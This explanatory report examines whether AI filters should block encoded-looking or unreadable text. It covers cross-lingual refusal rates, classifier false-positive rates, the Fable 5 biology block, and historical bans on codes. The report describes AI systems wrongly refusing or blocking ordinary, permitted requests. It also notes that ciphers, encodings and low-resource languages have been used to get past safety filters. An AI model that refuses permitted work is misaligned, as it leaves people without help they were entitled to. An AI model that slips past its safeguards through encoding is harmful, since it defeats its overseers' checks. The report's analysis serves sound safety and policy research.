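Larger models were no better at filtering romanized Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues measured how well each filter ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score in nine of the languages rose from 0.65 for a small model to 0.81 for the two larger ones, but in romanized Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The filters' makers designed them to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech, so the exact figures may not carry over to other uses.

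Models also tend to refuse less in other languages than in English. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) gave models harmless requests worded like harmful ones in 60 languages. Olmo 3 refused 10.3% of them in English but an average of 2.7% in the other languages, and 0.3% in Swahili. Apertus, a Swiss model, refused 20.8% in English and 3.4% in Basque. There were exceptions, such as Llama 3.1's refusal rates of 10.4% in Hausa and 12.1% in Armenian, compared with 6.4% in English. All three were small open models with seven or eight billion parameters.

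Refusal rates may understate the loss to users, because an incoherent answer is no more useful than a refusal but isn't counted as one. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, and their answers were off-topic or incoherent more often in six African languages than in English.

In these results, speakers of small languages get few refusals today, largely because text that the system can't read receives a low score for harm. A fail-closed ban would block that text instead, so the languages that now have the fewest wrongful refusals could end up with the most.

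### How an average hides a small group

Suppose a filter checks a million harmless answers. Of these, 999,000 are in languages it reads well, and it blocks 0.1% of them by mistake. The other 1,000 are in scripts it can't read, and it blocks 95% of them.

| | Answers | Wrongly blocked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages the filter reads | 999,000 | 999 | 0.1% |
| Scripts it can't read | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
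| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,949 | 0.19% |

The operator would report a low error rate, about 0.2%, even though people who write in the rare scripts had lost almost everything. These numbers are invented, but Kreutzer and colleagues found the same effect in a real dataset. About 93% of its sentences were correct when every sentence was weighted equally, but only 72% when every language was.

Random checks wouldn't help much, because a sample of 2,000 answers would contain about two in the rare scripts. The operator has to test each language separately, and someone has to write the test cases. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, it takes about 200 cases per language to reliably detect a language with a 20% rate, and about 800 to detect one with a 15% rate. A failure rate of 95% would be obvious after 20 cases.

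Most people who write in a small language also know a larger one, so they could still get information from the model. They would lose help that has to be in their own language, such as a reading worksheet for a Cherokee class or a letter to a grandparent who reads only N'Ko. Switching to Latin letters would not help much, because a class learning the Cherokee syllabary needs text written in it, and filters also handle romanized text badly.

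The loss is smaller today than it might become, since models don't write many of these languages well. Models learn largely from web text, and Fukui found no usable Wikipedia paragraphs in Adlam. But a ban would also stop users from having a model copy, format or correct text that a person wrote.

### What it would take to read these languages

A filter designer could answer that a language the filter can't read is a real weakness, however much sympathy its speakers deserve. Two studies support this. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the internal signal that leads models to refuse harmful requests in English. In most cases, less than 10% of that signal remained when the requests were in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), only about half of at least one model's responses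 to attempted misuse in Japanese, Korean and Swahili were acceptable. But English isn't always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 versions of commercial models and found that 22 were easier to misuse in English than in languages with little training text.

Speakers of these languages would also benefit from filters that work, since they are as likely as anyone to be targets of abuse. So the better remedy is to extend filters to more languages, and some of that work is well under way.

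Neuwinger and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in 44 languages. They used a program to turn a few thousand English examples into more than a million harmful and harmless prompts, some with local details. The table gives the results for languages other than English.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
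| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% |

Apertus improved in both respects, and Llama became much safer with little downside. Olmo also became safer, but it refused far more harmless requests, and its refusals in Swahili rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because human reviewers agreed that only 65% of the supposedly harmless prompts were harmless. The training also worked in 16 languages it had not included. For Apertus, the share of harmful requests answered in those languages fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

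Developers can make other improvements with few resources. Setting a fairer threshold for the Kazakh detectors required only a sample of local human writing. *AfriGuard* (2026) built filters for ten African languages that are small enough to run on modest computers, though they still work better in English. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a filter for Russian, was trained on both harmful and harmless text with odd spelling, so that it would not treat odd spelling alone as evidence of harm.

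Better tokenizers would help too. In work described in *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026), Churchill and Skiena gave a small Llama model separate tokens for characters it lacked, which improved its internal representations of 12 languages with little training text. The method in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* shortened an average Tifinagh sentence from 269 tokens to 182.

None of the 60 languages that Neuwinger and colleagues covered uses N'Ko, Adlam, Cherokee or Tifinagh. A developer who wanted to cover these scripts would have to pay native speakers to write examples, check translations and judge the filter's mistakes. A few hundred test cases per language would not cost a large company much, but collecting enough text to train on could take years, and a language with a few thousand speakers may never have enough.

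## What has happened when AI filters reacted to encoded-looking text?

Encoded strings have already set off the filters against weapons content on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model that Anthropic released in September 2025. On its help page for users of the Claude app, Anthropic warns that base64 strings, git commit hashes, hexadecimal sequences and other encoded data can trigger these filters. It says this is because such text can resemble a jailbreak, an attempt to trick a model into breaking its rules.

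The filters check questions as well as answers, so a hash the user pastes in can cause a block even if the model never repeats it. Anthropic gives no figure for how often this happens.

### Advice for app users and for developers

App users who need to include an encoded string should explain in the surrounding text how and why they are using it. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* gives stricter advice to developers, whose programs send requests to the model directly. It tells them to consider whether the string is essential.

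Suppose a developer wants to know why commit `b83f0d2` broke some tests. In the app, they could add "b83f0d2 is the git hash of the commit that changed our date code". A program that sends a project's history to the model could leave out the hashes by running `git log --format=%s`, which lists only the commits' titles. Titles are enough for a summary of the week's work, but an agent that has to undo a commit needs the hash.

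Both groups can also switch to Claude Sonnet 4, an older model with different safeguards. An app user sees the error and can switch right away. A developer has to write code in advance that detects the block and resends the request to Sonnet 4. Without that code, an overnight job may fail.

### Did Anthropic mean to block codes?

The warning is not a ban on output. The filters were meant to find weapons content, and they blocked a harmless string as a side effect.

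Anthropic partly intended its filters to react to codes. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions for an early filter on users' questions, which guarded a 2024 model against requests about chemical weapons. The filter had to flag anything completely unintelligible, and any conversation in which the user tried to teach the model a cipher, a new language or another form of encryption, whatever the content.

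For comparison, the team tested filters that were ordinary Claude models following written instructions. One checked the model's answers and had to flag any that used a cipher, a new language or another form of encryption, which is close to a blanket ban. All the comparison filters increased refusals on real traffic more than the specially trained filter did, but Sharma and colleagues don't report how many of the extra refusals involved encoded text.

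Taken literally, the rule about teaching would apply to a pupil who explains the Vigenère cipher before asking for an exercise, and perhaps to a Cherokee speaker who teaches the model some vocabulary. It would not apply to a commit hash, because a hash isn't a message in code. But Anthropic trained the filter on examples, so it may well react to anything that looks like disguised text. That would explain the warning about hashes, although Sonnet 4.5's filters may have had different instructions.

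In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of the filters, and 339 people got past at least the first of eight levels. Anthropic later listed ciphers and encodings among the most successful methods. A filter that ignored encoded-looking text would have remained vulnerable to them.

### How often the weapons filters blocked harmless requests

The published error rates are for all kinds of requests combined. The first three rows of this table come from Sharma and colleagues, and the last from Cunningham and colleagues.

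| Version of the filter | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | share of Claude traffic refused | about 44% |
| Improved prototype | false positives on Claude traffic | about 1.74% |
| Chemical-weapons version | rise in refusals over 5,000 conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
| Version tested on Sonnet 4.5, December 2025 | share of queries refused | 0.05% |

The prototype refused so much because the researchers had put robustness first. They brought the rate down largely by giving the filter many more examples of harmless topics and by resetting its thresholds. The later rise of 0.38 percentage points, about 19 conversations out of 5,000, was not statistically significant.

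When it released Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic announced that it had cut its filters' false positives to a tenth of their original level and half their May 2025 level. It did not give the underlying rates. The help pages warned about hashes even after this improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues obtained the 0.05% figure by running a new filter on real traffic for a month in "shadow" mode, recording what it would have blocked. The figure includes any justified refusals, so the false-positive rate may be lower. Anthropic describes the result as an 87% drop from the first system. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is only about a third.

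Much of the difference between 0.38 and 0.073 probably comes from the choice of threshold. On one public collection of chats, Sharma and colleagues accepted false positives of up to 5% for single questions, while Cunningham and colleagues set the older design to refuse 0.1%. An operator can reduce false positives by blocking less, but this risks missing more attacks.

The newer filter also checks suspicious requests a second time. Its first stage, which examines the model's internal activity and uses little compute, flagged about 5.5% of traffic and passed it to a more accurate filter. The first stage flagged about 110 requests for every one that the system refused. If a commit hash sets off only the first stage, the user doesn't notice.

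A filter's average block rate can be low even when its rate for particular subjects is much higher, as with rare scripts. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 conversations about chemistry from a public collection and found that the filters blocked 3.4% of them, in addition to the 3.6% that the model refused. On chemistry questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the false-positive rate was 26.05%, compared with 1.50% on an easier chemistry test.

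Larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggested to the researchers that the smaller ones weren't good enough at chemistry. A larger filter would be no better at interpreting a hash. People whose messages are full of hashes may encounter these mistakes much more often than average, but neither team measured encoded-looking text separately.

### Claude Fable 5 and the biology filter

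The best-documented case of a company deliberately blocking harmless requests concerns biology. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 as a safe version of its most capable model, Mythos 5, for general use. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model less than three months earlier.

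Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as it later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It knew this would frustrate people with ordinary questions, but it believed the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

Other filters covered chemistry, cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one of them flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions, but the filters could be extremely broad. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered the fallback. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally.

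Independent testers had to decide how to score a model that sometimes passed its questions to another one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Vals AI, a testing company, published two sets of results:

| Test | Counting the fallback model's answers | Counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

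Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8's answers to the questions stopped by the filters no longer counted. The gap between the two scores comes from the answers Opus 4.8 got right, so the filters must have stopped at least 37 of every 100 questions. The same change in scoring lowered Fable 5's score on the overall index by less than a quarter of a point.

The lower GPQA score matters most to developers, because a program that used the model directly got a refusal unless its developer had turned fallback on. Fallback was automatic in Anthropic's own apps.

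On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the filters intervened in about 35% of tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on June 12 because of US export controls. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Access returned on July 1 with a new filter that blocked the method in over 99% of cases. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the filter also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

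It also explained that it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". With a wide margin, a request has to look clearly safe to get through, so someone who finds a small hole in the filter usually reaches only harmless material, not dangerous answers. Supporters of a ban on encoded text could make the same argument for blocking hashes and base64 icons as a margin around hidden messages.

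In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter by rewriting its rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asking experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retraining it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research.

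Users may also have to pay for an answer they don't get. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, if a filter stops an answer partway, the company charges for the question and the part already written. It also charges for some refusals that come before any answer, including those from the biology filter, to make organized attacks on the safeguards more expensive.

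### How far the biology case applies to encoded text

A ban on encoded text could appear to do as little harm on average as the biology block did if few test questions call for a base64 string or a hash. The Vals results show how much the choice of test matters.

The quick improvement in August is a poor guide to what would happen with encoded text. A filter can learn from examples to tell a student's question about how vaccines work from a request for help growing a dangerous virus, because the two differ in meaning. A filter can also decode base64, but no set of examples can teach it to tell a hash from encrypted text.

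Falling back to a weaker model is also less reassuring when the output is encrypted. A weaker model's answer about biology is safer because the model is less capable and the filter can read the answer. If the weaker model writes an encrypted string, the filter still can't read it, though the hidden content is likely to be less dangerous.

Encoded text would also turn up in more places than biology does. People usually know when they are asking about biology, but a programmer may not know that a folder contains thousands of hashes. Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. If a filter reacted the same way to encoded-looking text, it could stop a coding agent as soon as the agent opened a lock file.

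Anthropic currently lists requests about offensive hacking, certain areas of biology, copying the model, and some kinds of AI development as likely to fall back from Fable 5. Encoded text is not on the list. Hashes may still cause trouble, though, because the Fable 5 filters also check for jailbreak attempts, and hashes caused problems for Sonnet 4.5 because they resembled jailbreaks.

### Developer reports and their likely causes

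Developers often complain about blocked work, but few of their reports point to encoded text. The closest report is on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models. In *Latest upgrade / Request blocked by Anthropic / Linux 3.4.20*, someone replying to a blocked user recalls seeing the same error when people put huge binary files into a prompt. The reply doesn't show whether the files' format, size or contents caused the error, and its writer assumed the blocked user hadn't included such files.

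Another Cursor user reported in *Claude opus 4.7* that the model's provider blocked edits as small as changing `true` to `false`, which contains nothing that looks encoded. Something else the editor sent with the request could have caused the block, but the error message gave only Anthropic's usage policy as the reason.

Some blocked jobs involve encoded-looking data, but that probably isn't why they were blocked. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026), an independent developer's list of blocked jobs, includes installing firmware, the built-in software of a device. Firmware is binary data, and programmers often handle it in hexadecimal. But the list also includes routine security audits and work to make the user's own software safer, which don't necessarily involve any unusual format. The developer blames the cybersecurity filter, which is consistent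 with all three examples. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* also defines what the company blocks by activity, such as writing ransomware.

Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* explains that this error generally comes from efforts to stop Claude from reproducing existing material. A long passage from a published book could trigger it, even in plain English. A programmer who sees the error after asking for a file full of hashes might well misread it and blame the hashes.

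In October 2026, game developers and hobbyists reported many refusals from Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* links them to an alleged new instruction not to recreate a specific existing game, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Users also complained that Claude would not help them analyze a Windows crash report or remove unwanted software from a television. A crash report contains a lot of hexadecimal, but removing software from a television may not involve any, and the common factor seems to be taking apart someone else's software. OpenAI reportedly deactivated the account of another person who was trying to remove unwanted software from a television, probably also because of the task.

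Two complaints about Microsoft's filters show similar confusion over causes, though neither involves encoded text. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a user asks a chatbot to send a report on the tenth of each month, and the filter flags the request as a jailbreak. In *How to fix innocuous prompts being flagged as jailbreaks?*, Suard (2024) describes the same problem with questions about industrial valves.

Two other complaints involve languages other than English. In *Avoiding jailbreak flag at a Generation flag in RAG*, a Polish question about credit risk was also flagged as a jailbreak and was still failing on the fifth attempt. The user in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* found false positives much more common in French than in English. One person's tests can't show that Microsoft's filter is generally stricter in French, but they suggest that even a major language can cause problems.

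Microsoft treats requests for encoded output as a form of attack, so a false positive caused by base64 would probably appear under the same "jailbreak" label. A developer therefore can't tell from the label whether the format caused the false positive.

There is less public evidence about OpenAI and Google. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first check on biology sorts requests by topic, so a hash in an ordinary programming question is less likely to trigger it. Google's warning about perplexity filters was a prediction, not a report of blocked work.

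Few cases have been confirmed, but that is weak evidence that they are rare. Error messages name a policy but not the string that triggered the block, and users never see some blocks. If Anthropic's output filter stops a reply before any text appears, Claude Code sends the request again, and the user sees an error only if the filter stops the second reply too.

A developer could test whether commit hashes make a particular filter block more requests by sending the same harmless requests twice, once with hashes and once with readable labels such as `v3.1`. If the filter blocks 0.05% of ordinary requests, it would block about one of 2,000 requests with labels. If hashes raised the rate to 0.5%, it would block about ten of the 2,000 requests with hashes.

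## What did earlier bans on coded messages block, and what did they exempt?

People banned messages they could not read long before AI filters existed, and historians and courts have recorded some of the harmless text those bans blocked. Governments at war banned codes in letters and telegrams, and similar rules still apply in prisons, amateur radio and company email. The people in charge always worried that an unreadable message could hide something dangerous, but in each case they eventually allowed some.

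### Chess, knitting and flower orders in wartime

The United States began censoring messages to and from Hawaii an hour after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. *The War on Words* (McDaniel, 1972) describes how the new Office of Censorship then took over censorship of all mail, cables and phone calls crossing the border. The office wanted to keep military information, especially the movements of merchant ships, from Germany and Japan. More than a million letters a day passed through its postal stations, which employed over 10,000 people at the peak, though censors did not read every letter.

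The office prohibited private codes. But any words can be a code if two people have agreed on what they mean, so the censors also had to worry about text that looked ordinary. They barred chess games, students' grades, knitting instructions and even small children's scrawls from international mail. In 1943 American and British officials stopped people from ordering flowers by cable, in case the type, number or color of the flowers meant something.

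VICE's *The Spy Who Checkmated Me* describes how censors blotted out the board on cards from US servicemen who played chess by mail, so the opponent could not see the move and the game had to stop. VICE found very little information on whether spies had ever used chess to send coded messages. Knitting could also raise suspicion. *Censorship*, a short 1940 item in the New Zealand newspaper Patea Mail, reports that Russian border guards held a traveler for some hours while they studied her knitting book.

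The Allied forces occupying Germany wrote an even broader rule. Military Government's *Censorship Regulations for the Civilian Population of Germany* (1947) covered letters, telegrams, phone calls and carrier pigeons. The regulations banned codes and secret inks, as well as shorthand, braille, crossword puzzles, chess problems, unintelligible drawings and music manuscripts. Phone conversations had to be "readily understandable", and censors could refuse a call in any language except German, English or French.

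A filter today might also mistake chess notation, braille and written music for cipher. The ban on braille did more harm then than it would now, because a blind German who wrote in braille had no braille display or converter and had to find someone else to write the letter.

Enforcing the American rules also wasted the government's time. Many ten-year-old boys belonged to clubs that exchanged letters in homemade invisible ink. McDaniel reports that postal censors could not tell these letters from a spy's, so every one led to an investigation, and FBI agents often had to explain to parents why their son should stop. The law allowed ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, but a visit was usually enough to end the letters.

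Some people did send secret messages. Ernest Lehmitz, a German agent who ran a boarding house on Staten Island, wrote to Spain and Portugal in invisible ink. Velvalee Dickinson, a New York doll dealer, disguised information about warships as chat about broken dolls. Both were caught for reasons other than a letter looking like code. Censors intercepted Lehmitz's first letter because it was going to a suspicious address, and the FBI identified him by comparing his handwriting with travelers' baggage declarations. One of Dickinson's letters carried the return address of a woman in Seattle. When it came back from Argentina, the woman, who had not written it, gave it to the FBI.

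Officials reported that no merchant ship was lost or damaged during the war because of an intercepted message. Supporters of strict rules can cite this record, but the office also banned any mention of ship movements in plain English, so nobody can say how much the ban on codes contributed.

### What the wartime censors let through

A complete ban on codes would have disrupted trade, which the war effort depended on. To save money on cables, companies used commercial codes, which replaced common phrases with short code words listed in published books. The office allowed nine of these codes, as long as each message started with a symbol that identified the book, such as BENCOM for *Bentley's Complete Phrase Code*. A censor who had the book could look up every word. In effect, these codes were encodings like base64, and the opening symbol worked like a label that tells a program how to decode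 a string.

As a second exception, the office let certain banks and other businesses include a "test word", usually the first or last word of the message, to prove that the message was genuine. The censor could learn nothing about the message's meaning from this word, just as a filter can learn nothing from a hash or the signature on a login token. The office accepted test words because the firms were known and had an obvious need for them.

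The office handled foreign languages mostly by hiring people who could read them. Its postal censors included translators for more than 100 languages, among them Papiamento, a Caribbean language, and Hindustani in braille. Phone calls were harder because the censor had to follow them live. The first rules for international calls allowed only English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the last three only when a translator was available.

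Cable censors could also reword a message instead of blocking it. This preserved the meaning but could destroy a prearranged code. Futility Closet (2016) retells a story from the First World War in which a British censor changed "Father is dead" to "Father is deceased". A reply soon came through the same office, asking "Is father dead or deceased?" Rewording suits prose because most senders don't mind which of two synonyms arrives, but it would ruin a hash or a key, where every character matters.

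### Prison letters in languages the staff can't read

The warden of a US federal prison may reject a letter that contains "a code". The rule, in eCFR's *General correspondence*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, also covers escape plans and threats. It is meant to keep prisoners from organizing crimes or endangering the prison. The rule does not define a code, and US Chess' *The Check Is in the Mail* reports that some prisons forbid chess by mail because they treat the notation as a secret code.

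The rule has several safeguards. eCFR's *Correspondence* requires the warden to tell both the sender and the prisoner why a letter was rejected, unless the letter concerns a crime. Either can appeal, and a different official must decide the appeal. Staff may not read properly marked mail from lawyers and courts, and prisoners in low-security prisons can usually seal their outgoing letters. eCFR also lets the warden reject any book or magazine "written in code" but forbids a standing list of banned titles, so someone has to look at each one.

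Restrictions on foreign languages have led to more litigation than restrictions on codes. Yu Kikumura, a prisoner in Marion, Illinois, complained that the prison had rejected Japanese books, letters, newspapers and magazines more than 20 times. In his notices, the warden explained that publications in Japanese might endanger security because staff could not review them. The same argument is made for a fail-closed filter, which blocks whatever it cannot check. The prison had made no effort to find a translator. After Kikumura sued, it found a prison employee in Colorado who read Japanese, and from January 1993 it sent the publications there for checking.

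In *Yu Kikumura v. C.A. Turner* (1994), the Seventh Circuit found the original policy unconstitutional. The judges reasoned that the warden had rejected every item because he was unable to decide whether any of them was dangerous. They held that a prison could not restrict a prisoner's rights without looking into other options and their cost. They did not say how much a prison has to spend. The warden owed no damages because earlier cases had not clearly established the right.

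Other prisoners have lost their cases. A Missouri prison at first let Richard Yang, who spoke very little English, write in Chinese, but later stopped him. The Eighth Circuit upheld the restriction in *Yang v. MO Dep't of Corr* (2016), noting that he could still write in English and receive visitors, and that the state did not have to pay for translation. English letters and visits were of little use to Yang because, according to Prison Legal News' *Eighth Circuit Finds No Constitutional Right to Communicate in Chinese*, his whole family lived in China and spoke no English.

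Two Iowa cases suggest that the cost of reading prisoners' foreign-language letters mattered a great deal. A prisoner who wrote in Lao won because a refugee center could have translated his letters for free, according to vLex's *Thongvanh v. Thalacker*. A bilingual prisoner who wanted to write to his family in Spanish relied on that ruling and lost. Prison Legal News' *Damages Denied to Bilingual Iowa Prisoner Prohibited from Writing Family in Spanish* reports that the court pointed to the free translation in the earlier case and to the phone calls and visits open to the second prisoner. The law is still unsettled, according to *A Note on Foreign-Language Materials* (2020) in A Jailhouse Lawyer's Manual.

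California sets a deadline instead. Under CDCR's *Non-English Language Mail*, the state prison system's rule, staff can hold a letter while they look for a translator, and must tell the prisoner if this adds more than five business days. If they still can't translate it 20 business days after that notice, they have to deliver it anyway, so a lack of translators can't delay a letter indefinitely. But this also means that someone who writes in a rare enough language can get a message delivered without staff understanding it, which a rule that blocks untranslated mail is meant to prevent.

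### Amateur radio and the test of purpose

Amateur radio operators in the United States may not send "messages encoded for the purpose of obscuring their meaning". An older international rule required amateurs in different countries to use "plain language" with each other. A 2003 conference replaced that requirement with one that depends on the purpose of the encoding, and the United States changed its rule to match (Federal Register, 2006).

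The new wording suits the hobby better. Few people can understand Morse code by ear, but anyone can learn it, and an operator who uses it is not trying to hide anything. The rules in eCFR also let operators use unlisted digital codes, as long as they aren't trying to hide their meaning. Officials who have doubts can order a station to stop using such a code, or to keep a record that can be converted back into the original information. The international rule explicitly allows secrecy only for the signals that control amateur satellites. Without this exception, a stranger who overheard a command could copy it and interfere with the satellite.

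The Federal Communications Commission's *In the Matter of Don Rolph* (2013) gives a practical reason for the ban. Amateur radio operators largely police themselves by listening to one another and noticing when somebody is running a business or breaking another rule, which works only if they can understand what they hear.

Don Rolph had petitioned the commission for another exception (RM-11699). Amateurs often help when a disaster knocks out normal communications, and Rolph wanted to let them encrypt sensitive data, such as medical information, during emergencies and training exercises. He argued that the agencies they serve expect encryption and that the ban limited how much amateurs could do. One supporter reported that talks about providing backup communications for a city's hospital had broken down over encryption.

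More than 300 people and groups commented on the petition, and opponents outnumbered supporters two to one. Almost no public safety agencies backed it. The ARRL, the national association for amateur radio, knew of no emergency agency reluctant to use amateurs because of the ban on encryption. Many opponents thought encryption would make emergencies worse, because stations without the key could not help. Another opponent feared that some foreign governments would restrict amateur radio rather than tolerate encrypted messages.

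The commission dismissed Rolph's petition in September 2013 but left him free to try again. Part of its reasoning was that a report to Congress had described many emergencies in which amateurs had helped, and the ban did not seem to have hindered them in any. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a list of successful operations would leave out a hospital that turned amateurs away for lack of encryption, just as a list of finished programs would leave out a developer who gave up after a block. The public safety agencies' silence is better evidence that the ban did little harm.

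A later dispute shows how easily a rule about a message's purpose can become a rule about its form. New York University asked the commission to declare that the rule also covers messages that "cannot be readily decoded over the air". ARRL (2019) objected that this was vague and could weaken the existing prohibition. Under the university's reading, an operator with nothing to hide could break the rule by using a method that other people's equipment handles badly. A ban on any text a filter can't decode has the same problem, because whether a message is legal depends on what the receiver can decode.

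### Password-protected attachments at work

Company email is the closest of these cases to a language model because software applies the rule. Data loss prevention programs scan messages for material that should not leave the company, such as customer records, but they cannot scan the contents of password-protected files. In Microsoft Purview, an administrator can block emails with password-protected attachments or with files that the program failed to scan. Google offers businesses a related setting for incoming Gmail messages, because a locked file could contain a virus. It applies to encrypted attachments from senders Gmail does not trust, and the administrator can choose to show a warning, send the message to spam or quarantine it.

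These rules tend to block emails from people who are careful about privacy. An accountant may put a password on a payslip to keep strangers from reading it, and the rules then block the email because of the password.

Both products allow exceptions to their rules. Gmail's setting exempts trusted senders, and an administrator can release a message from quarantine. Purview can let the sender override a block by giving a business reason or reporting a false positive. A company that tracks these overrides can roughly measure how often its rule is wrong, though some people will override correct blocks too. The override also depends on trust, since the company knows the sender and can ask about the file later.

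### Why these exemptions are hard to copy

The wartime lists were easy to apply because a clerk could recognize a crossword without asking who made it. For the same reason, they also blocked thousands of harmless habits. The amateur radio rule allows most harmless codes, but someone has to judge why an operator used one. Amateurs hold licenses and identify themselves on the air, so officials know whom to ask.

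A language model's output filter would have to make that judgment in seconds. At the peak of wartime censorship, 10,000 employees handled a million letters a day, or about 100 each. If an AI service wrote 100 million answers a day and one in 100 contained encoded-looking text, reviewing those answers by hand at the same pace would also take 10,000 people, and users would wait hours for an answer that now takes moments. The agent that undid a faulty commit wrote hashes at five of its seven steps, so it could have waited five times during one repair. Human reviewers would also be no better than the filter at judging hashes.

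Licensed exceptions are also harder to arrange for language models. The wartime office could approve a few banks, and a prison can recognize a lawyer's envelope. A model provider could likewise approve business customers, but most people who need a hash or a base64 icon have no license. An anonymous user who abuses an exception also has less to lose than a radio operator or a bank.

In other ways, a language model is an easier case. Software can decode base64 or translate Japanese almost instantly, so the shortage of people able to read the messages, which decided some of the prison cases, matters much less for common formats and widely spoken languages. The censors also had reason to fear very short messages, because one flower order could contain a ship's sailing date, whereas instructions for making a weapon need far more room than a commit hash provides.

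The comparison also makes a ban on encoded answers look harsher than it would be. A prisoner whose letter doesn't arrive may have no other way to hear from home, but a programmer whose assistant refuses to write a base64 string can usually generate it with a command and is free to send it to anyone.

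## How many harmless answers would a blanket ban block, and at what cost?

Losing one minute to a blocked answer hardly matters, but a large AI service writes billions of answers a day. The total time lost depends on how many of them contain text that looks encoded, and nobody appears to have published a count. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their users' conversations private, so outside researchers mostly study public collections. One of the largest is WildChat, whose participants got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers share their chats.

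### What public chat records contain

Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) come closest to a count in *WildCode Revisited*. They searched 837,989 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found code from the model in 82,843 (9.9%). Of these, 264 referred to hash functions and 1,380 contained something that looked like a password or access key. Many were placeholders for the user to fill in. After a classifier removed the likely placeholders, 209 conversations remained, and a manual check found real secrets in 111.

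These numbers are only a rough indication, because code can call a hash function without containing a hash, and a search for keys would miss base64 images, commit hashes and percent-encoded URLs.

Even the share of conversations with code is uncertain. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found code formatting in 90,290 of about 1.04 million WildChat conversations, or 8.7%. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) put the share at 18.4% in a later version with 3.2 million conversations. Some of the increase may not come from ordinary users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge, irregular spikes in the later WildChat traffic and excluded everything from September 2024 onward.

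LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public collection, is a poor substitute. About 70% of its conversations are with Vicuna, an early open model, and its website encouraged people to compare models.

Since WildChat is public, anyone could search it for encoded strings. They would first need a definition that a computer can apply.

### StarCoder 2's definition of encoded text

The makers of StarCoder 2, an open model for writing code, needed such a definition to keep files full of raw data out of its training text. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, describe a filter that looks for three patterns:

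| Pattern | What matches |
|---|---|
| Base64 | at least 64 characters in a row, each a letter, a digit, `+`, `/`, `=` or a line break |
| Hexadecimal | at least eight separate two-digit values in a row, such as `3C` or `0x3C` |
| Unicode escapes | at least eight in a row, such as `\u00e9` |

The first pattern, written as a regular expression, is `[a-zA-Z0-9+/\n=]{64,}`. The square brackets list the permitted characters, `\n` is a line break, and `{64,}` means 64 or more of those characters in a row.

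A SHA-256 hash written in hexadecimal has exactly 64 characters, all of them letters or digits, so it matches the base64 pattern although it isn't base64. A full git hash has 40 characters and doesn't match. It doesn't match the hexadecimal pattern either, because its digits run together instead of forming separate pairs. Other strings from everyday programming also fall on both sides of the line:

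| Text | Longest run of permitted characters | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| lodash's value in a lock file | 88 | yes |
| SHA-256 hash | 64 | yes |
| SHA-384 integrity value for a web script | 64 | yes |
| Orange icon in the login page | 48 | no |
| Full git hash | 40 | no |
| UUID | 12 | no |
| `YWRtaW4=` in a Kubernetes Secret | 8 | no |

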